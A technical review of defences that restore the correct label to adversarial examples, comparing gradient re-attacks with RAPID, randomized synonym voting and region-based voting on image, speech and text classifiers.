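The choice of re-attack made little difference. The largest gap between re-attacks for any one attack and dataset was 3.4 percentage points, for DeepFool examples on MNIST, and most gaps were below one point. With 1,000 examples, a rate near 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the table gives no reason to prefer one re-attack for LocalSearch examples. FGSM is the simplest and needs only one gradient.

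A rectifier that needs even less computation would return the label with the second-highest score. The top two labels tie on the decision boundary, so the second label for a HopSkipJump example should nearly always be the original one, and finding it takes no gradient. Morimoto and colleagues show that re-attacks work on these examples, but they don't test whether re-attacks work better than this simpler method. A re-attack is more useful when an example lies well past the boundary, because the label with the second-highest score may then not be the one with the nearest boundary.

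These rates also come from conditions that favour the rectifier. Every input was a successful adversarial example, so no detector could make a mistake, and the attacker accepted any wrong label. Targeted attacks lowered the rates, sometimes by a lot.

### Speech

A re-attack needs only a gradient and a label, so it should work on sound as well as images. Morimoto and colleagues tested this with BC-ResNet-8, a network that recognizes short spoken commands. They used 1,000 recordings from Google's Speech Commands dataset, 100 for each of ten commands, and kept the re-attack settings from the image experiments.

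The re-attacks rectified 97.9% of the FGSM examples, at least 99.6% of those from BIM and DeepFool, and all of those from Carlini–Wagner and JSMA. However, the experiment was limited to white-box attacks because LocalSearch succeeded on only 0.3% of the recordings, too few to study. HopSkipJump was also left out. The experiment supports the claim that a re-attack can handle another kind of data, but it provides no evidence about speech examples made by query attacks.

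### Text

Text poses a further problem because a defender can't change a word by 0.001, so a re-attack has to replace whole words, as the attacks themselves do. *The Best Defense is Attack* (Yang and Li, 2023) presents RAPID, a rectifier of this kind for text altered by word substitution. Morimoto's group has since proposed a re-attack designed for Japanese text classification. *敵対的事例に対する日本語処理モデルの頑健性向上の試み* (Akimoto, Morimoto and Ono, 2025) reports that this re-attack rectifies adversarial examples while preserving accuracy on normal text.

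RAPID needs training because it includes its own detector. Yang and Li first attack every training text with three methods. PWWS replaces words with synonyms, based on each word's importance and how much the replacement changes the classifier's scores. BAE deletes words to find which ones matter, then uses a language model to replace words or insert new ones. TextFooler also substitutes words, but with constraints on meaning and fluency. Yang and Li then train one language model on the clean and altered texts together. It outputs a label learned from clean texts, a prediction of whether the text is adversarial, and a label learned from altered texts.

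When a new text arrives, RAPID proceeds as follows:

1. The model labels the text and judges whether it is adversarial. If it judges the text to be clean, the label stands.
2. Otherwise, RAPID attacks the text with PWWS, replacing words with synonyms until the present label changes. It produces three repaired versions in this way.
3. It compares the model's internal representations of the three versions and returns the label of the version most similar to the other two.

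The third step helps keep a repair from putting the example in an unrelated class. Without it, the share of repaired examples fell by up to 4.4 percentage points, with the largest drop on a dataset with ten labels.

Unlike Morimoto and colleagues' rectifier, RAPID re-attacks with a black-box method, PWWS, which uses the model's scores rather than its gradients. In one of Yang and Li's examples, an attack changed four words of a film review, including "knows", which became "screw". RAPID changed "screw" to "bang", which restored the original label. As in the linear example, the re-attack did not restore the input. The other three substitutions are still there, and the repaired sentence makes no more sense than the attacked one.

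Yang and Li tested RAPID on four datasets. AG News contains news sorted into four topics, Yahoo! contains questions sorted into ten, and SST2 and Amazon contain reviews labelled positive or negative. The table gives their results, in per cent, for a classifier based on BERT, a 2018 language model. "Repaired" is their measure of how many adversarial examples got their original label back.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack | Accuracy under attack | Detected | Repaired | Accuracy after repair |
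|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 94.3 | PWWS | 32.1 | 90.1 | 95.9 | 92.4 |
| AG News | 94.3 | TextFooler | 50.5 | 90.3 | 96.8 | 92.1 |
| AG News | 94.3 | BAE | 74.8 | 57.6 | 96.3 | 93.6 |
| Yahoo! | 76.5 | PWWS | 5.7 | 87.3 | 92.5 | 69.4 |
| Yahoo! | 76.5 | TextFooler | 13.6 | 87.5 | 93.5 | 70.5 |
| Yahoo! | 76.5 | BAE | 27.5 | 82.5 | 96.3 | 73.1 |
| SST2 | 91.7 | PWWS | 23.4 | 94.0 | 98.6 | 89.9 |
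| SST2 | 91.7 | TextFooler | 16.2 | 94.0 | 99.9 | 89.7 |
| SST2 | 91.7 | BAE | 35.2 | 79.0 | 99.3 | 89.8 |
| Amazon | 94.2 | PWWS | 15.6 | 97.3 | 99.99 | 94.4 |
| Amazon | 94.2 | TextFooler | 21.8 | 93.9 | 99.99 | 94.0 |
| Amazon | 94.2 | BAE | 44.0 | 80.6 | 99.99 | 93.9 |

The repair rates of nearly 100% on the review datasets are weak evidence that the re-attack works. These datasets have only two labels, so once the detector has recognized a successful adversarial example, switching to the other label is always right. AG News and Yahoo! are better tests because they have more labels, and there the re-attack chose the correct label for 92.5% to 96.8% of examples. That is a good result with ten labels, though somewhat below what Morimoto and colleagues achieved against most attacks on images.

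The last column probably overstates how well the whole system works, because it seems to give the accuracy that re-attacking would achieve if RAPID detected every successful adversarial example. On AG News, BAE reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 74.8%, so it fooled the classifier on about 19.5% of texts. RAPID detected 57.6% of these. If it repaired 96.3% of those it detected, accuracy would return to only 85.6%. Repairing 96.3% of all successful adversarial examples would give 93.6%, the figure Yang and Li report. In all twelve rows, the reported accuracy is closer to the second calculation than to the first.

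RAPID was also more sensitive to the choice of re-attack than the image rectifier was. When Yang and Li re-attacked with BAE instead of PWWS, the share of repaired BAE examples on Yahoo! fell from 96.3% to 83.8%. They conclude that the choice matters little, which is true of the two-label datasets but not of Yahoo!. Training on adversarial texts also helped. Without it, the share of repaired TextFooler examples on Yahoo! fell from 93.5% to 78.4%.

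RAPID did worse against attacks that its detector had not been trained on. Against CLARE, which uses a language model to rewrite parts of a text in context, RAPID detected 60% to 65% of adversarial examples and repaired 59% to 62%. It repaired nearly everything it detected, so most of its failures came from the detector rather than the re-attack. In 2023, Yang and Li also had ChatGPT-3.5 write 100 adversarial examples for each dataset, and RAPID repaired 61% to 82% of them.

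Searching for replacement words makes the re-attack slow. On a single graphics card, repairing one text took between 0.6 and 4.6 seconds, while classifying a clean text took less than 0.01 seconds. Repair was still faster than the original attack in nine of the twelve combinations of attack and dataset. Yang and Li attribute this to the fragility of adversarial text, which keeps most of its original meaning and so needs fewer changes to restore the label than the attack needed to remove it.

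## Why some examples return to the wrong class

A re-attack can fail in three ways. It can stop before the label changes, so the example keeps its wrong label. It can cross into the region of a third class, because that region is nearer than the original one or lies in between. Or it can head in a poor direction and miss the original region even when that region is the nearest.

A blocked path and a poor direction both produce a new label that is also wrong, so the rectification success rate doesn't show which one occurred. An experimenter, who knows the original label, could find out by comparing the distance to the original region with the distance to the nearest other region. Morimoto and colleagues don't report this comparison, but they report how far each re-attack moved, in what direction, and how often it failed when the attacker had chosen the wrong label.

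### How far the re-attack has to go

Unlike HopSkipJump, LocalSearch has no step for finding the decision boundary, so the rectifier has to move LocalSearch examples further. The table gives the mean L2 distance, in thousandths of a unit, that the examples moved when re-attacked with FGSM, BIM and DeepFool, in that order.

| Dataset | LocalSearch examples | HopSkipJump examples |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 153.7 / 141.8 / 169.4 | 1.4 / 0.1 / 7.6 |
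| CIFAR-10 | 35.2 / 30.5 / 19.4 | 2.8 / 0.1 / 0.6 |
| ImageNet | 19.4 / 2.6 / 1.4 | 19.4 / 0.1 / 0.1 |

On CIFAR-10, changing the label again took a move 13 to 300 times as long for the LocalSearch examples as for the HopSkipJump examples, depending on the re-attack. These moves were still tiny compared with the original attack. LocalSearch had shifted the images by 5.756 units on average, and the DeepFool re-attack changed their labels within about 0.02 units.

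A re-attack with a low limit can stop too soon. This is probably why the success rate on LocalSearch examples from CIFAR-10 was 15 points lower when FGSM could change each pixel value by at most 0.001. That limit allows a move of 0.055 units, about 1.6 times the mean distance these examples needed. The low limit had little effect on examples from the other attacks, where the rate fell from 1.000 to 0.981 for DeepFool and by no more than 0.001 for the rest.

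Raising the limit to 0.01 recovered all 15 points. Raising it to 1, which lets the re-attack push every pixel value to the end of its range, recovered nothing more. The remaining 9% of examples therefore almost certainly changed to a wrong label. At the normal settings, few if any failures happen because the re-attack stops before the label changes.

The FGSM figures for ImageNet look odd, because FGSM moved the LocalSearch and HopSkipJump examples by the same 19.4 thousandths while BIM and DeepFool moved them by very different amounts. The likely reason is that 19.4 is the length of a single search step. If FGSM changes each of d pixel values by s, it moves the image by s√d. With s = 0.00005, this gives:

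- MNIST: 0.00005 × √784 = 0.0014
- CIFAR-10: 0.00005 × √3,072 = 0.0028
- ImageNet: 0.00005 × √150,528 = 0.0194

All three match the HopSkipJump figures to the last printed digit. FGSM apparently changed the label of nearly every HopSkipJump example on its first step, so these figures give only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. The same is true for LocalSearch on ImageNet, but not on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, where FGSM needed an average of about 13 and 110 steps, respectively.

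This reading conflicts with the published step size, which is 20 times larger. A second pass that divided the first successful step into 20 smaller ones would explain the difference. According to release notes on the *Foolbox* page of Safety CLI's Python package database, version 0.12.4 improved FGSM "to handle smaller epsilons". That is consistent with such a pass, but the notes don't give a step size, so the value of 0.00005 is an inference from the distances.

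This inference isn't needed to show that LocalSearch examples on ImageNet lie next to the boundary, because BIM and DeepFool also changed the examples' labels within 0.003 units. The short distance to the boundary is consistent with the high success rate on these examples, 0.98 to 0.99.

Raw distance from the boundary poorly predicts how often re-attacks succeed across datasets. LocalSearch examples lay several times further from the boundary on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, yet re-attacks rectified more of them. However, clean MNIST images also lie further from the boundary. The mean perturbation of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that works, gives a rough measure of that distance. BIM had to move LocalSearch examples by 19% of this measure on CIFAR-10, 10% on MNIST and 2% on ImageNet. Success rates rose as this percentage fell, from 0.911 on CIFAR-10 to 0.937 on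 MNIST and 0.989 on ImageNet. With DeepFool's distances, however, CIFAR-10 and MNIST are about equal at 12%, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

The distance DeepFool moves examples also doesn't explain some differences in success rate within one dataset. On ImageNet, it moved FGSM and Carlini–Wagner examples almost equally far (0.0044 and 0.0046 units), but rectified 92.3% of the FGSM examples and 99.3% of the Carlini–Wagner ones. The FGSM examples were nearly eight times as far from their originals as the Carlini–Wagner examples were. A large step in one direction may be more likely to end beside a third class, even if it ends close to a boundary.

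### Which way the re-attack goes

Morimoto and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between each re-attack and the reverse of the original attack. A cosine of 1 means the re-attack points straight back toward the original image, and 0 means it is at a right angle to that direction. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool re-attacks had a mean cosine of 0.978 for Carlini–Wagner examples and 0.342 for HopSkipJump examples. For LocalSearch examples, the mean was 0.008 with DeepFool and 0.001 with FGSM or BIM, yet these re-attacks restored the correct label to 91% of the examples.

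The cosine for LocalSearch has to be low, because the attack changes a few pixels strongly while an FGSM re-attack changes every value by the same amount. If an attack alters a share p of the values, all by equal amounts, its cosine with FGSM can't exceed √p. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan report that LocalSearch altered about 0.5% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, so the maximum is about 0.07. On CIFAR-10 it altered 3.2% of the pixels, so the maximum is 0.18.

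Even these values require the re-attack to reverse the direction of change in every altered pixel. A mean of 0.001 on CIFAR-10 implies that it did so for only slightly more than half of them, about as many as by chance. LocalSearch makes extreme changes without regard to the gradient's sign, and the gradient at the adversarial example describes only the effect of very small changes, so there is little reason to expect their directions to agree.

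The re-attack can succeed even when it moves at right angles to the original attack. Many thousands of directions are at right angles to any given line, and the re-attack follows one in which the scores change quickly. As in the linear example, the distance to a nearly flat boundary along the reversed attack is the shortest distance divided by the cosine. For LocalSearch on CIFAR-10, DeepFool's averages give 0.0194/0.008, or about 2.4 units. Reversing the attack would have covered 2.4 of the 5.756 units back to the original before the label changed, while the re-attack reached the same boundary after 0.02. Dividing one average by another gives only a rough estimate, but it shows how a short sideways move can change the label just as a much longer move back would.

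Morimoto and colleagues suggest that the examples lie where the wrong label's region bulges into the original label's region. From inside such a bulge, many directions lead to the original label.

A low cosine therefore doesn't mean that a re-attack has moved in the wrong direction. On ImageNet, FGSM re-attacks rectified 99.9% of examples made by JSMA, which also changes only selected pixels, with a mean cosine of 0.006. They rectified only 92.6% of examples made by FGSM itself, although the mean cosine was higher, at 0.316.

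A re-attack does go the wrong way when it misses the original region although that region is nearest. Suppose an image has only two pixel values. In raw score, the original label is 0.5 behind the present label. It catches up by 10 for each unit that the first value rises, and the second value makes no difference. A third label is 0.55 behind and catches up by 6 per unit of either value. The distances are:

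- to the original label: 0.5/10 = 0.05
- to the third label: 0.55/√(6² + 6²) = 0.065

DeepFool moves the example toward the original label and reaches it. FGSM keeps only the signs of the gradient, so it raises both values by the same amount. The third label's score then gains 12 per unit on the adversarial label's score and equals it after a rise of 0.046. The original label would need a rise of 0.05, so FGSM returns the third label.

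This kind of error probably causes few of the failures with LocalSearch. FGSM, BIM and DeepFool choose their directions differently, yet their success rates on these examples differed by at most 0.2 points on CIFAR-10. If one method's shortcuts caused the failures, the rates should differ more. All three rely on gradients near the adversarial example, so a misleading gradient there could make them all fail. Morimoto and colleagues don't say whether the three re-attacks failed on the same examples, which would help settle the question.

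### When a third class is nearer

The nearest region may simply not be the original one. Suppose an attack has turned a stop sign into "give way" and overshot the boundary. The raw score of "speed limit" is now 0.4 below that of "give way", and the gradient of the difference has length 8. For "stop", the gap is 1.0 and the gradient has length 10. DeepFool estimates the distances as follows:

- to "speed limit": 0.4/8 = 0.05
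- to "stop": 1.0/10 = 0.10

The re-attack moves the example 0.05 units toward "speed limit". Over that distance, the gap for "stop" shrinks by at most 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, so at least 0.5 remains when the gap for "speed limit" reaches zero. The label then changes to "speed limit", and the re-attack ends with the wrong answer.

Following the full gradient doesn't help here. If these are the only three labels, their scores are 0.49 for "give way", 0.33 for "speed limit" and 0.18 for "stop", so "speed limit" has more weight in the gradient than "stop". If the directions toward the two labels are at right angles, a move along the gradient reaches "speed limit" after 0.061 units but would take 0.177 units to reach "stop".

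Overshooting the boundary makes this failure possible. The further an attack goes past it, the more easily another region can be nearer than the original one. An untargeted HopSkipJump example lies on the edge of the original region, so "stop" would be almost level with "give way", and a third label would have to be even closer to be chosen. The near-perfect success rates on these examples fit this explanation.

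The nearest label isn't always the one with the second-highest score. If the gradient for "speed limit" had length 3 instead of 8, its distance would be 0.4/3 = 0.133, and DeepFool would correctly move the example to "stop". A rectifier that chose the label with the second-highest score would still return "speed limit".

Research on attacks suggests that gradient length matters in real networks too. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) chooses which wrong label to aim for by dividing the model's confidence in each label by the length of that label's gradient. Earlier attacks used confidence alone. With this ranking, a single attack fooled the classifier on every image that AutoAttack, a widely used collection of attacks, fooled, and on several more. These attacks started from clean images, so the results support the distance estimate but don't show how often a third class misleads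 a re-attack.

### When the attacker chooses the label

Targeted attacks test the effect of other classes more directly. Morimoto and colleagues ranked the labels by their scores on each clean image and targeted the second, third, fourth or fifth. The re-attack remained untargeted, because a defender doesn't know which label to aim for. They left out LocalSearch, partly because of limits in Foolbox.

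The table gives the range of success rates over the three re-attacks, followed by the mean perturbation size for the second-ranked and fifth-ranked targets.

| Dataset and attack | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Perturbation size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HopSkipJump | 0.994–0.999 | 0.968–0.971 | 0.952–0.958 | 0.926–0.928 | 1.56 to 2.15 |
| CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | 0.992–0.999 | 0.920–0.939 | 0.882–0.906 | 0.828–0.863 | 0.43 to 0.66 |
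| ImageNet, HopSkipJump | 0.728–0.820 | 0.602–0.692 | 0.565–0.637 | 0.517–0.568 | 40.0 to 53.4 |
| ImageNet, Carlini–Wagner | 0.972–0.987 | 0.878–0.892 | 0.830–0.849 | 0.806–0.833 | 0.16 to 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 0.957–0.966 | 0.270–0.271 | 0.152–0.153 | 0.122 | 1.06 to 9.18 |

In every row, the rates are lower for lower-ranked targets. To make the fifth-ranked label the top one, an attack has to move it above the original label and three others. Any of those three may be the last one it passes, in which case that label, instead of the original, lies just across the boundary from the finished example.

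HopSkipJump's binary search does not prevent examples from returning to the wrong class. In an untargeted attack, the search finds the edge of the original region, so the original label is always on the other side. In a targeted attack, it finds the edge of the target region, where any label can be on the other side, so even an example almost exactly on the boundary can be next to the wrong class. On CIFAR-10, re-attacks rectified at least 99.1% of the untargeted HopSkipJump examples but only 83% to 86% of those aimed at the fifth-ranked label.

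Morimoto and colleagues attribute the falling rates to larger perturbations, but the Carlini–Wagner results on ImageNet suggest that size is only part of the explanation. Between the second and fifth targets, the mean perturbation grew by about a quarter, from 0.160 to 0.201, while the failure rate rose from 1–3% to 17–19%. Different neighbours explain this rise more easily than the small increase in distance does.

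Rectification worked much less well on HopSkipJump's ImageNet examples, where the success rate fell from 0.73–0.82 for the second-ranked label to 0.52–0.57 for the fifth. These examples are a poor test of rectification because the attack seems to have converged badly, as it did in the untargeted experiment. A perturbation of 53.4 units corresponds to a typical change in each pixel value of about 14% of the full range, which people would probably notice. Since each run started from a photograph of the target class, some results may still have looked partly like that photograph, in which case the target label was not plainly wrong.

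The choice of re-attack also mattered more on these examples. For second-ranked targets, FGSM rectified 72.8% and BIM rectified 82.0%. FGSM's shortest step, about 0.019 units, may carry an example across a narrow region or past the nearest boundary, while BIM can take much smaller steps. Morimoto and colleagues don't examine the difference. However, FGSM did slightly better than BIM on Carlini–Wagner examples aimed at the fifth-ranked label.

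Re-attacks worked worst on examples made by one-step FGSM. On CIFAR-10, their success rate fell from about 96% for the second-ranked label to 27% for the third and 12% for the fifth, which is close to the 11% expected from guessing among the nine other labels. For examples made by BIM, which follows the same kind of gradient in several smaller steps, the success rate at the fifth rank was about 85%.

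The difference comes from the length of FGSM's single jump. FGSM computes the gradient at the clean image and moves in a straight line until it reaches the target. Reaching the fifth-ranked label on CIFAR-10 took a mean of 9.18 units, or about 0.17 in each pixel value, compared with 0.44 units for BIM. The gradient at the clean image gives little information about regions so far away. A change of 0.17 in every value is not small, so an attacker who had to keep the perturbation inconspicuous could use few of these examples. Morimoto and colleagues nevertheless call one-step FGSM a particular threat to their rectifier.

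Morimoto and colleagues mapped where such examples went using t-SNE, a method that places points in a plane so that close neighbours stay together. The maps show two failures on CIFAR-10, both from FGSM attacks on the fifth-ranked label. In one, the re-attack moved the example into a class that appears on the map between its wrong label and its original one. In the other, the example started close to its original class but moved into a different class.

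These maps are weak evidence for the two explanations. t-SNE doesn't preserve long distances, straight lines or the shapes of regions, so a class that lies between two others on the map may not lie between them for the classifier. Two chosen examples also can't show how common each kind of failure is. A better test would measure how far each failed example was from its original region and from the region it entered.

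### What the wrong label reveals about the original

The wrong label itself carries some information about the original one. Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022), in *On the Reversibility of Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much by guessing the original label without looking at the adversarial image at all. Their method works as follows:

1. Attack a set of images and record the wrong label of each result.
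2. For each wrong label, average the scores that the classifier gave to the clean images that ended up there.
3. When a new adversarial example arrives, look up its wrong label and return the label with the highest average.

On MNIST, guessing the original label from the network's habitual confusions between labels was correct for 40% of the images attacked with untargeted FGSM, compared with 11% for a random guess. In Morimoto and colleagues' experiment, re-attacks restored the correct label to over 99% of FGSM examples on MNIST. The networks and attack settings differ, but the gap is large enough to show that a re-attack relies mostly on information from the image, not on these confusions.

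Li and colleagues also tested the method on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. For a ResNet-50 classifier, the first guess was right for 18.7% of DeepFool examples and 16.3% of untargeted FGSM examples. A random guess would be right about 0.3% of the time. The original label was among the first five guesses for 44.5% of the DeepFool examples and 37.7% of the FGSM examples.

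Untargeted attacks tend to end in a class that was already close to the original. DeepFool changed the label of 66% of the images to the class ranked second on the clean image, and that of 92% to a class ranked second to fifth. For FGSM, the figures were 41% and 74%. In most untargeted examples, the original and wrong regions are therefore likely to touch, which gives a re-attack the best chance of restoring the correct label.

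However, the original label can be predictable even when the two classes' regions are not neighbours. When Li and colleagues had FGSM aim for the label with the lowest score, the first guess at the original label was still right 6.0% of the time. Images of the same kind of scene tend to share a least likely label, so that label helps identify the original even though the two classes have little in common. The success rate fell to the chance level of 0.3% only when the attack chose its target at random. A defender could use how often each original label leads to a given adversarial label to choose between two candidates whose boundaries are about equally near. Unlike a re-attack, this would first require examples made by the same attack.

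The wrong label also became less informative when the attack had to give it a higher score. Without a minimum score, untargeted FGSM gave the wrong label an average score of 0.48 on AlexNet, an older network, and the method recovered 15.8% of the original labels. When Li and colleagues required a score of at least 0.6, the rate fell to 10.3%, and at 0.9 it was 8.3%. They believe the attack often can't reach such high scores in the class it would normally enter, and ends up in a less usual one.

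A score-based attacker could impose the same requirement but would need extra queries and probably a larger perturbation. The resulting examples would lie further from the boundary, and more of them might have a third class as their nearest neighbour.

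## Rectifying by a vote among altered copies

One misleading gradient or one nearby third class can make a re-attack fail. A voting rectifier tries many directions at once and needs no gradient:

1. Make many copies of the input and alter each one at random.
2. Classify every copy with the bare classifier.
3. Return the commonest label.

The vote can also detect adversarial examples, because an input is probably adversarial if the label chosen by the vote differs from the classifier's label for the input itself.

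### Voting within a small cube

In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, Cao and Gong (2017) draw the copies from a cube centred on the input, so each pixel value differs from the input's by at most r.

The idea came from two observations about a single MNIST image of a zero. Cao and Gong used three versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack to get the zero classified as each of the other nine digits, then classified 10,000 random points in a cube with r = 0.3 around each result. The classifier labelled almost all the points around the clean image as zeros. For most of the 27 adversarial examples, it also labelled most of the surrounding points as zeros, even though it misclassified the examples themselves.

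If r is too small, the cube doesn't reach the original label's region, and if r is too large, the cube takes in regions with other labels even around clean images. Cao and Gong raise r from zero in steps of 0.01 until the vote becomes less accurate than the classifier alone on 5,000 clean images. They keep the largest r before that drop, so that an attacker has to move the input further to win the vote. This search requires no adversarial examples. It gave r = 0.3 for MNIST and 0.02 for CIFAR-10. With 1,000 points per input, the vote matched the classifier's accuracy on clean test images, which was 99.4% for MNIST and 90.1% for CIFAR-10.

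Their main tests used white-box attacks on 100 images from each dataset. The DeepFool results measure rectification most clearly, because DeepFool made one example per image and any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker. All of these examples fooled the classifier when it ran without the vote, but the vote recovered the original label for 66% of them on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10. The vote did much worse against JSMA, which, like LocalSearch, changes a few pixels strongly. With one try for each of the nine wrong labels, JSMA fooled the vote on 98% of MNIST images and all CIFAR-10 images. Cao and Gong suggest that attacks on a few pixels leave their examples further from the decision boundary.

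The results for targeted attacks can overstate how often the vote restores the original label. The success rate of the targeted Carlini–Wagner attack in the L2 norm fell from 100% to 0.2% on MNIST and 2.6% on CIFAR-10. But a targeted attack fails whenever the vote returns any label other than the one the attacker chose, so some of these failures may have ended in a third class.

Cao and Gong also tried attacks that go further past the boundary. One lengthened a finished perturbation in the same direction. On MNIST, it won the vote for the chosen label in at most 64% of cases, when the perturbation was twice its original length. Beyond that length, the examples began to enter other regions. A stronger version made the Carlini–Wagner attack give the wrong label a larger lead, using the smallest lead that worked for each image. It succeeded every time, but its perturbations were on average about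 a third larger on MNIST and 44% larger on CIFAR-10 than those needed against the classifier without the vote.

### What a vote needs from the boundary

If the rectifier adds random noise of length p to an input with d values, the noise moves a copy only about p/√d along any one direction, as with HopSkipJump's random queries. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is 55.4, so noise of length 1 typically moves a copy 0.018 units toward or away from the nearest boundary.

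In high dimensions this movement follows a normal distribution closely, with a standard deviation of p/√d. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance t, the share of copies that cross it is about

Φ(−t√d/p),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. DeepFool re-attacks moved LocalSearch examples on CIFAR-10 by 0.0194 units on average. With t = 0.0194 and p = 1, the share is Φ(−1.08), or about 14%. With p = 0.1 practically no copies cross, and with p = 10 about 46% do. More noise brings the share closer to half, but it never gets there, because half of all random directions lead away from a flat boundary.

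Voting then recovers the original label less often than a single altered copy would. If each of 25 copies has a 14% chance of crossing back to the original label, that label wins a majority less than once in 100,000 votes. If the chance is 46%, it wins about a third of the time. With 1,000 copies at the same 46%, it wins less than 1% of the time, because a larger sample more reliably reflects the true majority, which has the wrong label.

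In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) prove a result for linear classifiers with two labels. If the vote is taken over unlimited copies altered by normally distributed noise, it gives every input the same label as the classifier itself, so it can't rectify any adversarial examples.

The original label can win a majority only if its region curves around the example. Suppose five flat pieces of boundary meet at right angles, each 0.0194 units from the example, with the original label on the far side of every piece. With noise of length 1, a copy has an 86% chance of staying on the wrong side of any one piece, but only a 0.86⁵ = 47% chance of staying on the wrong side of all five. The other 53% of copies get the original label, so it wins the vote. A re-attack would succeed with one piece or five, since it needs to cross only one,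 and the nearest is equally close in both cases.

### Swapping words for synonyms

In text, the random changes can directly alter the words that an attack such as PWWS has replaced. Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, argue that the replacements depend on one another, so disturbing some of them can undo the whole attack. In a preliminary test, they blanked out 40% of the words in attacked news reports. Half of these reports regained their correct label, while accuracy on clean reports stayed above 90%.

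Blanking out words also destroys meaning, so their method, RS&V, uses synonyms:

1. Set aside the most frequent 2% of words, such as "a" and "the", which stay as they are.
2. Make 25 copies of the text. In each, choose 60% of the words at random (80% for long texts) and replace each with a random synonym from a dictionary or a table of words with similar meanings.
3. Classify the copies and add up their raw scores for each label.
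4. If the label with the highest total differs from the present label, flag the text as adversarial and return the new label. Otherwise keep the present one.

Adding up the classifier's scores gives more weight to copies it labels with high confidence. If an attacker has changed four words and the method has a 60% chance of replacing each one, it replaces at least one of them in 97% of copies.

In one of their examples, TextFooler had changed the label of a news item about a security flaw in web browsers from science and technology to world news. Some of the random synonyms were poor, such as "blue" for "puts" in one copy, but the vote still returned science and technology with 93.6% confidence.

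Each cell of the table gives a BERT classifier's accuracy in per cent on 1,000 texts from each dataset, first without RS&V and then with it. IMDB consists of film reviews. The PWWS and TextFooler attacks use the classifier's scores, while HLA uses only its labels.

| Dataset | Labels | Clean | PWWS | TextFooler | HLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 94.9 / 94.6 | 74.9 / 91.3 | 61.3 / 92.5 | 62.0 / 92.3 |
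| IMDB | 2 | 91.9 / 92.1 | 26.7 / 88.2 | 9.5 / 89.1 | 15.7 / 89.9 |
| Yahoo! | 10 | 76.7 / 75.8 | 25.6 / 68.7 | 17.9 / 71.6 | 11.5 / 70.0 |

On Yahoo!, TextFooler lowered accuracy by 58.8 points, and RS&V recovered 53.7 of them (91%). Across the three attacks on AG News and Yahoo!, RS&V recovered 82% to 93% of the lost accuracy. This measure includes the errors RS&V makes as a detector, which a success rate measured only on known adversarial examples leaves out. Unlike RAPID, RS&V needs no training.

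Wang and colleagues then let the attacks query the defended system. On AG News, with a smaller network, accuracy under the five attacks they tried was 81% to 89%, close to the 84% to 88% they found when the attacks queried the undefended classifier. With an older defence that replaces rare words with common ones, accuracy fell from at least 76% to between 43% and 51%. Wang and colleagues think the random answers keep an attacker from learning which replacements help. An attacker could reduce this randomness by repeating each query and averaging the scores, but that would take many more queries. They don't report such an attack, so the result applies only to attacks that weren't designed to defeat a vote.

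### The same vote on images

Morimoto and colleagues adapted RS&V to images to compare it with their re-attack. They made 25 copies of each adversarial example, added random noise of a fixed L2 length p to all the pixels of each copy, and returned the majority label. The table gives the rectification success rates for the two black-box attacks, and its last column gives those of the FGSM re-attack.

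| Attack and dataset | p = 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | Re-attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocalSearch, MNIST | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.038 | 0.206 | 0.938 |
| LocalSearch, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.170 | 0.040 | 0.911 |
| LocalSearch, ImageNet | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.266 | 0.421 | 0.981 |
| HopSkipJump, MNIST | 0.551 | 0.963 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.650 | 1.000 |
| HopSkipJump, CIFAR-10 | 0.525 | 0.552 | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.144 | 1.000 |
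| HopSkipJump, ImageNet | 0.633 | 0.688 | 0.629 | 0.772 | 0.823 | 0.997 |

Even at the best noise length, the vote rectified only 17% to 42% of LocalSearch examples. Small noise fails because these examples lie far from the boundary, so at p = 0.1 or less most copies stay in the wrong region. HopSkipJump examples lie almost exactly on the boundary, so even the smallest noise moves many copies across it. At p = 0.001, their success rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were 0.551 and 0.525, close to the 50% that Morimoto and colleagues expected for an example beside a flat boundary.

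Noise that is too large puts the copies in many different regions. On CIFAR-10, noise of length 10 typically changes each pixel value by 0.18, and the vote then recovered no more than 15% of the examples from any of the seven attacks, probably because the classifier could no longer recognize the images. On ImageNet, noise of the same length is spread over 150,528 values and changes each by only about 0.026, and the vote still recovered 89% to 92% of the examples from the white-box attacks.

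The rates for LocalSearch were still rising at p = 10 on MNIST and ImageNet, so longer noise might have done better. The best length for CIFAR-10 may also lie between the lengths tested, which were tenfold apart. Morimoto and colleagues count the need to tune p as a disadvantage of voting. Cao and Gong's procedure reduces this disadvantage because it sets the amount of noise using only clean images. Noise drawn from their cubes has a typical length of about 4.8 on MNIST and 0.64 on CIFAR-10.

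Some white-box results were far above 50%. With noise of length 1, the vote rectified 99.9% of Carlini–Wagner examples on MNIST and 98.8% of BIM examples on ImageNet. Morimoto and colleagues take this as a sign that these examples sit in bulges of the wrong region, surrounded by the original region. The low rates for LocalSearch suggest that the original region seldom surrounds LocalSearch examples.

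The comparison favors the re-attack in one respect, because a re-attack always returns a new label, while the vote may return the present one, which counts as a failure. A voting rectifier behind a detector could ignore copies that keep the present label. If 14% of copies cross the boundary, at least one of 25 does so in about 98% of cases, and the most common new label among them could be the answer. Morimoto and colleagues don't report this variant. It might close much of the gap on LocalSearch examples, although a third class could still get the most votes.

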